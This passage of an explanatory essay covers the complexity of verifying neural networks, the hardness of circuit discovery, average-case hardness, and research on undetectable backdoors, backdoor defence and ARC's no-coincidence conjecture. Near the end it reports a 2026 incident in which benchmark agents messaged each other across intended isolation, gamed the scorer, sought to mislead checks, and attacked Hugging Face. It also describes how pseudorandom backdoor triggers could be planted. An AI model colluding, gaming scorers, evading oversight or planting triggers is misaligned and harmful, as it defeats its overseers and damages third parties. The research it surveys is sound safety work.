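Another candidate is **width**, the number of neurons in each layer. Earlier proofs used at least one neuron for each logical variable, so their hard networks were wide. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues proved in October 2026 that verification is NP-complete even for networks of width 4 with a single input between 0 and 1. Verification takes polynomial time at width 1, and widths 2 and 3 are open.

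Their proof encodes a whole assignment of truth values as one base-4 number, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment true, false, true becomes 0.131 in base 4, which is 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64. Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 creates gaps between the valid numbers. These gaps are necessary because the network's output can't jump from one value to another. The network reads one digit at a time and checks the clauses as it goes. Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid encodings, so the proof also needs a way to detect invalid inputs. It uses a small piece of network, applied repeatedly, whose output is zero only near the 2^n valid numbers.

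The verification problem is NP-complete even for networks with one input and width 4, where all of the difficulty comes from depth. Unless P = NP, this rules out any algorithm whose running time is exponential only in width and the number of inputs, because both are constant in these networks.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic with as many digits as the formula requires. On real hardware, however, a network with one input is easy to verify. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, enough for about 26 base-4 digits, so the construction can encode only about 26 variables, and a computer can try all 67 million settings. A 16-bit input has at most 65,536 values to test. The total number of input bits is therefore a parameter that does help, because a verifier can try every input when that number is small. This is infeasible even for a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, which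 has more than 24,000 bits.

The hard networks are also very sensitive. In the part that evaluates the clauses, a small change in the input can grow by a factor exponential in the number of variables times the number of clauses. Suppose instead that a network's output changes by at most ten times the largest change in any input, and that the auditor requires a safety margin of 0.1. Checking a grid with 50 points along each input then covers every input in between. But low sensitivity helps only when the number of inputs is also small. Five inputs require about 300 million points, which is manageable, while the 3,072 numbers in the small colour image require more than 10^5,000.

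The number of steps affects how hard verification is when a system applies the same network repeatedly, as a robot's controller does. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm keep the width at 4 and vary only the limit on the number of steps. If the limit is polynomial in the size of the input, deciding whether the system can reach a bad state is NP-complete. If the limit may be exponential, the problem is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, and with no limit it is undecidable. They conclude that certification gets harder as the depth or the number of steps grows, and that the remaining hope is to restrict the network's dynamics or its weights.

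### The parameter that verifiers use

Practical verifiers exploit a different quantity, the number u of **undecided** neurons, which are on for some permitted inputs and off for others. If the permitted inputs fill only a small box, many neurons are always on or always off within it, so they behave linearly there. A verifier can try all 2^u on/off patterns of the undecided neurons and solve one linear program for each, so verification is fixed-parameter tractable in u. With 20 undecided neurons, this takes at most about a million linear programs, but with 100 it could take about 10^30.

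Good verifiers need far fewer, because they first calculate bounds. For example, suppose the network computes

ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

for x between 0 and 1, and the specification requires the output to be at most 1. Both neurons are undecided. Each has an output between 0 and 1, so simply adding the two limits gives an upper bound of 2, which proves nothing. A better method places a straight line above each ReLU. On this range the first neuron's output is never more than x, and the second's is never more than 1 − x. The sum is therefore never more than 1, and the verifier has its proof without trying any patterns. The lines keep track of the fact that when one neuron's output is high, the other's is low.

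When the linear bounds are too loose, the verifier picks an undecided neuron and computes tighter bounds separately for the "on" and "off" cases. A SAT solver splits on variables in a similar way, and both methods take exponential time in the worst case.

The results for exact verification and its near relatives are as follows:

| What is small | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of inputs, with one layer of ReLUs | Polynomial for each fixed number, but W[1]-hard |
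| Number of inputs and width | NP-complete with one input and width 4 |
| Number of inputs and sensitivity, with a safety margin | Tractable |
| Total number of input bits | Tractable |
| Number of undecided neurons | Tractable |

The last parameter, u, meets most of the conditions for a good explanation. A verifier can calculate an upper bound on it before starting the search, and there is a clear reason for it to be small when the box is small. That reason no longer applies as the box grows. If the specification covers every possible input, there may be very few neurons that stay on or stay off throughout, and u can approach the size of the network.

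### What verifiers achieve

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in a contest called VNN-COMP. The 2025 contest had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report 11 teams and 30 sets, with 553 networks and 3,618 instances. Some of the problem sets were:

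| Task | Parameters in the network | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
| Image classification with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classification with VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The conditions to verify are all numerical. For example, a predicted engine lifetime must stay within a range, a larger input must never give a smaller output, or a small change to an image must never alter its label. For the drone controller, the system must be stable within a certain region.

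The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting on undecided neurons and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant.

The share of instances that a verifier solves is hard to interpret, because the problems' proposers choose how hard they are. For the small transformers, the proposers removed images where a standard attack found a counterexample and images that a simple bounding method could verify. They also made the transformers shallower and narrower than usual, because verifying transformers is difficult. One of the organisers entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, to measure how many instances need anything more sophisticated. It tries an attack, then calculates bounds, and gives up if neither works, and it came ninth out of 13.

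The largest network, VGGNet16, shows how the parameter u matters more than size. It has 138 million parameters, but some of its specifications let only a single pixel change, which leaves most of the input fixed. Others let all of the roughly 150,000 numbers in the image change slightly. The contest included only 18 instances for this network, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each, so its inclusion doesn't mean that networks of this size are routine to verify.

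A claim that a specification holds is also less certain in VNN-COMP than in the SAT Competition, where solvers must supply a proof. A VNN-COMP tool that reports a violation must produce the counterexample, but a tool that reports no violation doesn't have to prove it. The scoring discourages guessing, since a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Answering therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the answer is at least 94% likely to be correct. One entrant, SobolBox, samples a network's inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a specification holds if it finds no violation. Its developers describe these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

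Rounding is another reason a proof may not hold in practice. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample very close to the boundary can be valid in one piece of software and invalid in another. For 2026, they checked every counterexample in a fixed software environment, which makes the results reproducible but doesn't show which answer is right on a different computer.

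Frontier models are much larger than these networks. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and about 2 million times as many as the contest's small image transformers. Faster verifiers may narrow this gap, but a general guarantee for a language model would also have to cover every prompt it could receive, whereas the contest's image problems each cover only a small box around one image.

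### Finding circuits inside a network

Some researchers hope to gain assurance by looking inside a network instead of checking its outputs. They search for *circuits*, the parts of a network responsible for particular behaviours. If an auditor could find the circuit that makes a network refuse dangerous requests, for example, they might more easily work out when the network would fail to refuse.

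Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to answer interpretability queries about simple feedforward networks. One query is to find a small *sufficient* circuit, one that reproduces the network's output when the rest of the network is removed. Others are to find neurons that an experimenter could remove, or overwrite with values from another run, to change the output. They proved that many of these queries are intractable, and remain so even when features such as the network's depth and width are small. Many are also intractable to approximate.

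A small circuit may be hard to find because there are about 3 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 neurons out of 1,000. A large number of combinations doesn't prove that a problem is hard, as with the goals in Blokpoel's reduction, but here the hardness proofs rule out a shortcut that always works.

Adolfi and co-workers also found more modest queries that are tractable. One is to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which is sufficient and contains at least one neuron whose removal would make it insufficient. For a single input, one can put the neurons in any order and remove them from the front. The network gives the right output with no neurons removed and the wrong output with all of them removed (otherwise the behaviour needs no circuit). Somewhere in between, removing one more neuron must change the output from right to wrong. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 runs for a million neurons.

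The result may be of little use, since the circuit could still contain nearly the whole network. A slower method removes neurons one at a time until removing any remaining neuron would change the output. For 1,000 neurons this takes at most about 500,000 runs, which is feasible. But it can stop at a circuit much larger than necessary, because two neurons may cancel each other out, so removing either one changes the output but removing both does not.

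Both methods check a circuit on one input. Verifying that a circuit agrees with the full network on every input in a region is again a problem of the kind that Katz and co-workers proved hard. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees of such agreement. Without such a guarantee, a circuit explains the network's behaviour on the inputs researchers tried, but a rare trigger could activate neurons outside the circuit.

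## Problems that stay hard on average

Many of the hard instances described so far are artificial, such as networks built from a logical formula, but for some problems almost every instance is hard. Today's solvers fail on almost all random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold, and cryptography relies on problems that specialists believe no efficient method can solve for more than a tiny share of instances.

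### Levin's theory

Besides defining efficiency on average, Leonid Levin worked out in the 1980s how to show that one problem is at least as hard on average as another. Ordinary reductions are not enough. For example, the reduction from SAT to neural network verification turns random formulas into networks whose weights are all small whole numbers. Randomly chosen weights almost never produce such a network, so a verifier could fail on every network the reduction produces and still be fast on average over random networks.

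Levin therefore pairs each problem with a probability distribution over its instances, and adds a condition to reductions. For every instance y of the second problem,

Pr[the reduction outputs y] ≤ p(n) · Pr[y under the second distribution],

where p is a polynomial and the first probability is over random instances of the first problem. The condition stops a reduction from sending typical instances to extremely rare ones. If p(n) is 1,000 and a method fails on one in 100,000 instances of the second problem, then it fails on at most 1% of the first problem's instances when someone uses it through the reduction.

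Levin found that a problem about tiling a square is complete for the average case, meaning that if it is easy on average under a simple distribution, then so is every NP problem under a broad class of distributions. But few natural problems are known to be complete, and nobody has shown that random 3-SAT is one of them.

### Five possible worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that are consistent with what theorists can prove. To illustrate them, he imagined a teacher who wants to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting a problem he can't solve. The teacher must be able to show the class that the problem has a solution.

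| World | What is true there | What the teacher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as useful | Nothing, because Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the class can check |
| Heuristica | NP problems have hard instances, but these are hard to find | Find a hard problem, but only by working about as long as Gauss needs to solve it |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to generate, but not together with their solutions | Set a hard problem without knowing the answer |
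| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | Set a hard problem and then reveal the answer |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Agree on a problem and its answer with another pupil while Gauss listens |

People who expect hardness theorems about alignment to be harmless in practice are hoping that alignment problems behave as they would in Heuristica, where NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. Most cryptographers believe that we live in Cryptomania, where public-key cryptography is possible, although nobody can prove it. Even ruling out Algorithmica would require a proof that P ≠ NP. In Cryptomania, someone who wants to create hard instances can do so efficiently, but the instances people care about may still be easy, as many industrial SAT formulas are.

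### One-way functions and planted instances

To define *one-way functions* exactly, take a function f that is easy to compute, and suppose someone picks a random string x of n bits and publishes f(x). The function f is one-way if, for every efficient algorithm and every constant c,

Pr[the algorithm finds some x′ with f(x′) = f(x)] < 1/n^c

once n is large enough. The definition is about random x, so the existence of a one-way function is a claim about average-case hardness. It implies that P ≠ NP, but the converse is open.

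Multiplying two primes is the standard candidate for a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse on average. Anyone can work out that 1,009 × 2,003 = 2,021,027, but someone given only the product and trying each prime in turn has to test 168 of them before reaching 1,009. The gap grows with larger primes. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but in 2020 Boudot and co-workers needed about 2,700 years of processor time, spread over many machines, to factor a 250-digit number.

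Whether factoring is hard on average also depends on the distribution. About 88% of whole numbers have a prime factor below 100, so finding a factor of a randomly chosen number is usually trivial. The hard numbers are products of two large random primes of similar length.

Like the cryptographic SAT formulas, these products are *planted instances*, meaning their maker starts with the solution. By contrast, someone who generates a random 3-SAT formula usually doesn't know whether it has a solution. The maker of a planted instance can know something about it that nobody else can efficiently discover, even if they can inspect all of it.

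Factoring is probably not NP-complete, because if it were, NP would equal coNP, which few theorists believe. A large enough quantum computer could also factor efficiently. For both reasons, cryptographers want evidence of average-case hardness that doesn't depend on factoring.

### From the worst case to the average case

The best evidence that a hard problem stays hard on average would be a proof that if its typical instances are easy, then all its instances are. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) gives a simple example of how such a proof can work. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To compute 58 + 67 reliably, a user can pick a random number, such as 30, and have the program compute 58 + 30, 67 − 30 and then the sum of the two results. The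 answers are 88, 37 and 25, and 25 is correct.

All three answers are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. If the user repeats this with 101 different random numbers and takes the majority answer, it is right about 99% of the time, even if the program always gets 58 + 67 wrong when given it directly. Problems that allow this kind of correction are called *randomly self-reducible*. A method that solves most instances of such a problem can be turned into one that solves all of them, so if any instances are hard, a substantial share must be hard.

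Miklós Ajtai proved a result of this kind for *lattices* in 1996. A lattice is a regular grid of points reachable by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some basic steps. For example, the steps (5, 8) and (8, 13) generate a lattice in the plane. Both are fairly long, but 13 of the first minus 8 of the second gives (1, 0), which has length 1. Finding a short step is easy in two dimensions, but no known method is efficient in hundreds of dimensions, even on a quantum computer.

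Ajtai considered a related problem in which the input is a table of random numbers modulo q. The task is to find small whole numbers, not all zero, that combine the table's columns to give zero modulo q. He proved that an efficient method for solving even a modest share of these tables could be used to find fairly short steps in every lattice. This means that if even a few lattices are hard, almost all the random tables are hard too. The reduction starts with any lattice and blurs some of its points until they look like a random table. It then converts a solution for that table into a shorter step in the original lattice.

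A similar theorem for NP-complete problems would make average-case hardness follow from P ≠ NP. The lattice result does not provide one, because "fairly short" means within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible, and finding steps that short is probably not NP-hard.

Bogdanov and Trevisan gave evidence in 2003 that the usual kind of reduction cannot show that NP problems are hard on average from the worst-case hardness of NP-complete problems. They studied reductions in which all the random questions are fixed before any are answered. If such a reduction connected the worst case of an NP-complete problem to the average case of any NP problem, then "no" answers to NP-complete problems would have short checkable proofs, given a fixed hint for each input length. This would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite sequence of complexity classes built on NP, to its third level. Most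 theorists think the hierarchy does not collapse. The result does not rule out reductions in which later questions depend on earlier answers.

There is probably no simple, general way to turn an NP-hardness proof for an alignment problem into a proof of average-case hardness. Researchers have instead used assumptions from cryptography to show that inspecting AI systems is hard on average.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

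A model backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on particular trigger inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The bank can check the model's accuracy on ordinary applications, but it also wants to know whether the model has a backdoor.

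The paper contains two main theorems, which give the bank different kinds of access:

- **Queries only.** If one-way functions exist, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to a model from any training procedure. No efficient tester who can only run the models will find a single input on which the original and the backdoored model differ.
- **Full access.** If certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, there is a backdoor for a method called *random Fourier features* that stays hidden even from a tester who sees all the weights and the training data. This method trains a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random.

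The second theorem concerns an average over the random choices in training. Honest training produces one distribution of models and malicious training produces another, and no efficient test can tell the two apart. If a test flags 5% of honest models, it also flags almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones. Inspection therefore fails on typical backdoored models, not just on a few. The theorem assumes only that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, because a reduction in the tradition of Ajtai's shows that this implies the average-case hardness it needs.

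The theorem also has a consequence for *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Suppose a training method always produced models without adversarial examples. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in those models, there will be other models that no efficient test can distinguish from them but that have an adversarial example close to every input. No efficient test of the finished model could then certify that it is robust.

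The first theorem covers every kind of model, but someone who reads the weights might notice the backdoor. The second holds even against someone with full access, but only for simple networks, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether such backdoors would survive further training by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights. Both theorems concern models from a malicious trainer, so neither gives the share of honestly trained models that contain hidden behaviour.

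Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove two limits on filters outside a model, both under cryptographic assumptions. For some models, no filter much faster than the model can recognise all harmful prompts. In some settings, no efficient filter can recognise harmful outputs.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

One reply is that the bank doesn't need to know whether there is a backdoor if it can remove any that exist. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

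The method relies on random self-reducibility. Suppose the correct output for an input x is 3x + 2, and a model gets this right almost everywhere but has a backdoor at x = 10, where it outputs 0 instead of 32. A user who wants the answer for 10 can query the model on 4 and 7 instead. The model outputs 14 and 23, and the line through (4, 14) and (7, 23) gives 32 at x = 10.

When there are many input variables, the method draws a random line through the input of interest and picks two points on it so that each, taken by itself, is distributed like an ordinary input. The model is accurate on most ordinary inputs, so both answers are probably good. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad answers. Averaging the model's answers over inputs close to the suspicious one is a simpler defence, but it fails against an attacker who corrupts that whole neighbourhood.

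The number of queries does not depend on the number of variables n, and the method needs no new labelled data. Training a linear model from scratch would need at least on the order of n examples. However, the method loses precision by a factor of about 20n. With 100 variables, the model must be within 0.00005 of the correct linear function on most inputs for the method to give answers within 0.1 of it. Under an extra assumption about noise in the labels, a more elaborate version reduces the dependence on n to about n^0.9.

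The defence makes no assumption about how an attacker built the model, and the user can check the model's average accuracy on a random sample. Its security does require the correct answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial or another function with suitable structure, such as a shallow decision tree. This is a serious restriction for AI alignment, because nobody has shown that the right response to a prompt can be worked out from a language model's responses to other, random prompts. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work for real models.

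### Defence and learnability

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, make a different change to the problem. Their defender doesn't have to decide whether a model has a backdoor, only whether a particular input triggers it. They define success through a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some known class, such as decision trees of a certain size.
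2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the second function with the trigger, and must tell which.

The game is average-case over triggers but worst-case over functions and distributions. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could pick an original function and a trigger that made defence impossible.

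A defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability close to 1 exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's *VC dimension*. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes/no labels.

To win, the defender runs the suspect function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, learns a new function from the results, and checks whether the two functions agree on the input in question. A sample this small has at most about a one-in-five chance of including an input where the backdoored function differs from the original. The defender repeats the process and takes a majority vote. With ε at one in a million and a VC dimension of 1,000, each sample contains 200,000 inputs, and the defender provably fails at most about 1.5% of the time.

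This strategy can take exponential time, but an efficient defence exists if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples. For general polynomial-size circuits, however, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender does noticeably better than a coin toss. The proof assumes one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient observer can distinguish the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour.

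Defence can also take much less computation than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions about its input, and each path ends at a leaf that gives the answer. Suppose inputs are uniformly random, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and ε is 2^-60. If the original and backdoored trees disagree on the trigger, they disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves. The probability of that set can be at most ε only if the two paths contain at least 60 questions in total, so at least one path has 30 or more. A random trigger has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf that deep in the original tree. The long path is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree, and the defender can detect the trigger by counting the questions on one path.

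Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly when they are absent. They note that the analogy fails in one respect, because a deceptive system's triggers need not be random. They also find it unsatisfying to defend against a product of learning by learning again. They find the decision-tree defence more promising because it examines how the function reaches its answer. An auditor who watched the training process might also have an advantage. In their proof for general circuits, a defender who knew the secret key used to build the circuit could easily detect the trigger.

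### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did this work, has proposed a conjecture that would give inspectors grounds for optimism. Eric Neyman set it out in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It grew out of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, Gowers would expect an explanation.

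The formal version concerns *reversible circuits*, which map 3n input bits to 3n output bits without giving any two inputs the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about one chance in 1,024 of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. A random circuit should therefore have about 1,024 inputs that do this. If the circuit behaved like a random rearrangement of the inputs, the chance of having none would be about e^-1024, or 10^-445.

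Some circuits do have the property for a simple reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in ten zeros into an output ending in ten ones. ARC conjectures that a similar, if more complicated, explanation exists for every circuit with the property. More exactly, it conjectures that there is an efficient verifier as follows:

- **What it receives:** a reversible circuit and an advice string, which might describe the circuit's structure.
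- **What it must accept:** every circuit that has the property, given some advice string of polynomial length.
- **Where it may err:** for 99% of random circuits, no advice string may persuade it to accept. It may accept any of the other 1%, including circuits without the property.

The verifier must accept every circuit that has the property, which is a worst-case requirement, but its errors are limited only on average. Without the 1% allowance for errors, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which few theorists think is possible. Any circuit that reads n bits and answers yes or no can be turned into a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits. The new circuit leaves its input unchanged if the original answers yes to the first block, and flips every bit of the last block if the original answers no. An input ending in n zeros therefore produces an output ending in n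 zeros exactly when the original answers yes to the first block. The new circuit has the property if and only if the original never answers yes, and deciding that is coNP-complete. An infallible verifier would thus give every true claim of this kind a short proof.

The verifier also needs the allowance for errors because of circuits that pass their first n bits through unchanged and scramble the other 2n without any visible pattern. About 1/e of these circuits, or 37%, have the property, and there may be no way to explain which ones do. The verifier has to accept those that have it, so it will probably accept the rest as well. The conjecture allows this because circuits that leave a third of their input unchanged make up far less than 1% of random circuits.

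ARC rejected an earlier version in which the coincidence was that a circuit always outputs 1. A verifier could handle that version without an explanation by trying a few random inputs. Sampling does not settle the new version when n is large. With n = 100, finding one input that violates the property would typically take about 10^30 attempts.

For AI, the property represents a claim such as "no input makes this network cause a catastrophe". Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, take no position on whether the conjecture is true. They argue that if it is, rare behaviour leaves a structure that inspectors could detect, and that otherwise inscrutable circuits may be common and AI models may contain them.

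They propose a version about neural networks with random weights, in which the coincidence is that no input from a given set makes all the outputs negative. This is surprising only if the network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. Under a standard approximation for wide networks, they show that this depends on the *activation function* σ, which each neuron applies to its weighted sum. For deep networks, the outputs become nearly independent exactly when σ is nonlinear and its average over a standard Gaussian input is zero. ReLU, the usual choice in verification research, has a positive average, so different inputs lead to more and more similar outputs as the network gets deeper. Subtracting about 0.4 from each neuron's output makes the average zero and fixes the problem. The result is for untrained networks, and for most activation functions it requires width to grow exponentially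 with depth.

A proof of the conjecture would guarantee that a suitable advice string exists, but not that anyone could find it. The person who scrambled a circuit might be able to supply this explanation when nobody else could, much as the maker of a planted instance knows its solution.

As of 2026 the conjecture is open. The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists proving it as a research problem, although ARC suspects that a true version would be impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics. A verifier could still work without such a proof. The most definite progress is a conditional result. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms.

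*Competing with sampling* says that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) refocused in 2025 on a more concrete goal: understanding the outputs of neural networks better than random sampling can. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher's account that was online by June 2026, describes an algorithm for random networks of a standard type. The algorithm estimates a network's average output from its weights and, on average over networks, is more efficient than sampling.

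Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and using it requires the kind of explanation that would exist if the conjecture is true. The same researcher writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". If someone could obfuscate a model's weights, analysing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each new piece of structure as it forms.

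## Who or what selects the instances

A company that plants a backdoor in a bank's model creates a hard instance on purpose. Most instances of alignment problems arise in other ways, and their source determines which kind of complexity theory describes them. There are four main sources.

| Source | Example | Tool that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | A person's preferences | Average-case or smoothed analysis, or parameters measured on real examples |
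| A designer who wants easy instances | A controller built for a verifier to check | Fixed-parameter tractability |
| A training process | The weights of a language model | Experiments, and average-case analysis over the random choices in training |
| An adversary | A model with a planted backdoor | Cryptographic hardness, with worst-case analysis as a cautious limit |

Nature includes human psychology and history. Nobody chose people's preferences based on how hard they are to compute, so a probability distribution can describe them, if we can identify it.

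A designer can keep a parameter small by refusing to build anything for which it is large, whereas researchers who study SAT formulas or human goals have to discover whether it is small.

Worst-case analysis can overstate the threat from an adversary with limited computing power, because hard instances can exist without being easy to find, as in Impagliazzo's Heuristica. Such an adversary needs an efficient way to generate hard instances, which cryptography provides. A defence that works in the worst case is safe against every adversary, although it may guard against instances that nobody can produce.

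Training is the hardest source to classify. Gradient descent selects weights because they score well on the training objective, and how hard the network is to verify doesn't affect that score unless developers include it in the objective. Training could still produce mostly hard instances if most high-scoring networks are hard to verify. Researchers would have to test this by running verifiers on trained networks, as they ran solvers on SAT formulas.

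### The case for assuming the worst

Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases are rare. Quicksort, a sorting method, takes about n² steps on some lists of n items, but programmers use it because it usually takes only about n·log₂ n. For a million items, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion. Yao argues that we can't dismiss worst cases as rare when dealing with highly capable AI systems.

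One reason is that such a system is an optimiser, which searches for the options that best serve its objective rather than sampling them at random. If the objective differs from what people want, the search leads to edge cases that the system's designers overlooked. A more capable system is better at finding these cases. It can also do more damage, so people will tolerate fewer errors from it.

Yao adds that a single failure could be catastrophic or even existential, in which case good average performance is not enough. A system may also behave well in tests and badly in deployment, and it can change its surroundings until it faces situations unlike any in its training.

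*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* makes a similar argument about stakes. Suppose a system gains 1 unit in each of 999 successful uses but loses 10,000 units in a single failure. Its success rate is 99.9%, yet it loses about 9 units per use on average. The paper concludes that safety claims should require more stringent evidence as the possible failures become more severe and harder to reverse. It cites aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours only as an analogy, because alignment lacks the failure records and stable conditions needed to give such a number a clear meaning.

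These are good reasons to distrust an average over inputs, but the verification theorems are about the worst-case system, and the severity of a failure doesn't affect how long a verifier takes to check a given network. The stakes should affect what people decide when the verifier runs out of time. If they treat every unverified system as unsafe, a hard instance forces the developer to delay or cancel the product. This rule also gives developers a reason to build systems that verifiers can handle.

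Yao's point about changing surroundings shows a weakness in average-case analysis, which usually fixes the distribution before the algorithm runs. A failure rate measured on last year's prompts may not apply to situations the system itself creates.

### Loopholes and hard instances

An incident in July 2026 shows AI agents searching for edge cases. OpenAI ran a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known software weaknesses and retrieve a piece of data as proof of success. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, because it can be hard to tell whether a weakness allows a break-in.

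In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what followed. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and many of them worked on fooling the program that scored them. Within hours they could produce the required data for any task without doing it. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the data, so they also looked for ways to mislead that check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. About 700 agents went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

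The incident supports Yao's claim about optimisers. A typical sample of agents doing ordinary tasks would probably not have revealed these weaknesses. These agents found them because they were looking for a way to pass. For the impossible tasks, the correct answer was that no exploit existed, but such a claim generally has no short proof, and the benchmark rewarded only successful exploits.

But finding a loophole is different from producing a computationally hard instance. A loophole shows that a harmful input exists. If an agent finds one within hours, the instance was easy enough for the agent to solve, and an auditor with similar tools might have found the loophole first. In a hard instance, the agent's search would fail too, unless the agent had much more computing power than the auditor or information the auditor lacked. METR's findings do not show that the scorer or the agents were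 hard to analyse in this sense.

Checking can also become impractical when the work grows only in proportion to the amount of material, rather than exponentially. The investigators, two METR staff members and a contractor, had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts to analyse. At one minute per item, reading the messages and files alone would take one person about 146 eight-hour days. This was too much for three people, and they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

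### Whether training produces hard instances

Someone who wants a hard instance can easily plant one. A *pseudorandom function* combines an input with a secret key, and nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish its outputs from random bits. A saboteur could make a model misbehave only when one part of a prompt matches the function's output for the rest of the prompt. The saboteur has the key and can write such a prompt immediately. If the key is 128 bits long, someone without it who tried a billion keys per second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

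Yao uses this idea to argue that, for any alignment method that preserves a model's capabilities, someone can construct a model whose trap survives it. The argument depends on a person choosing the key and building the trap, so it doesn't show that training would create one by accident.

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that training may lead to the worst case without a saboteur. On this view, a model that hides bad intentions contains internal conflicts that make it easier to read. Training for coherence removes these conflicts, so models move towards the worst case, an "attractor", as they improve. Haralambiev also points out, correctly, that pseudorandom functions are hard to predict on average, not just in rare cases, but this matters only if trained models come to contain something similar.

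The evidence comes from one artificial task and two models, with about 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Haralambiev trained versions of them to respond with hostility to questions about losing weight. Some versions also learned to write a justification first, and simple detectors that read the models' internal activity often missed those versions. But anyone can predict when the hostility will appear by checking whether the question is about losing weight. The experiment therefore shows that some detectors can miss such models, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is computationally hard to predict. Haralambiev lists the complexity of such triggers as an open question.

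There is also reason to doubt that gradient descent would build a pseudorandom trigger. No efficient method can learn a pseudorandom function from examples, and gradient descent learns from examples. If developers rewarded a model for matching the outputs of a particular pseudorandom function, training would fail for the same reason that a detector would. This doesn't rule out training drifting towards some other function that nobody specified and that is equally hard to predict. A detector's failure would be weak evidence of such drift, because a better detector might succeed.

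### A dispute about learning human-like intelligence

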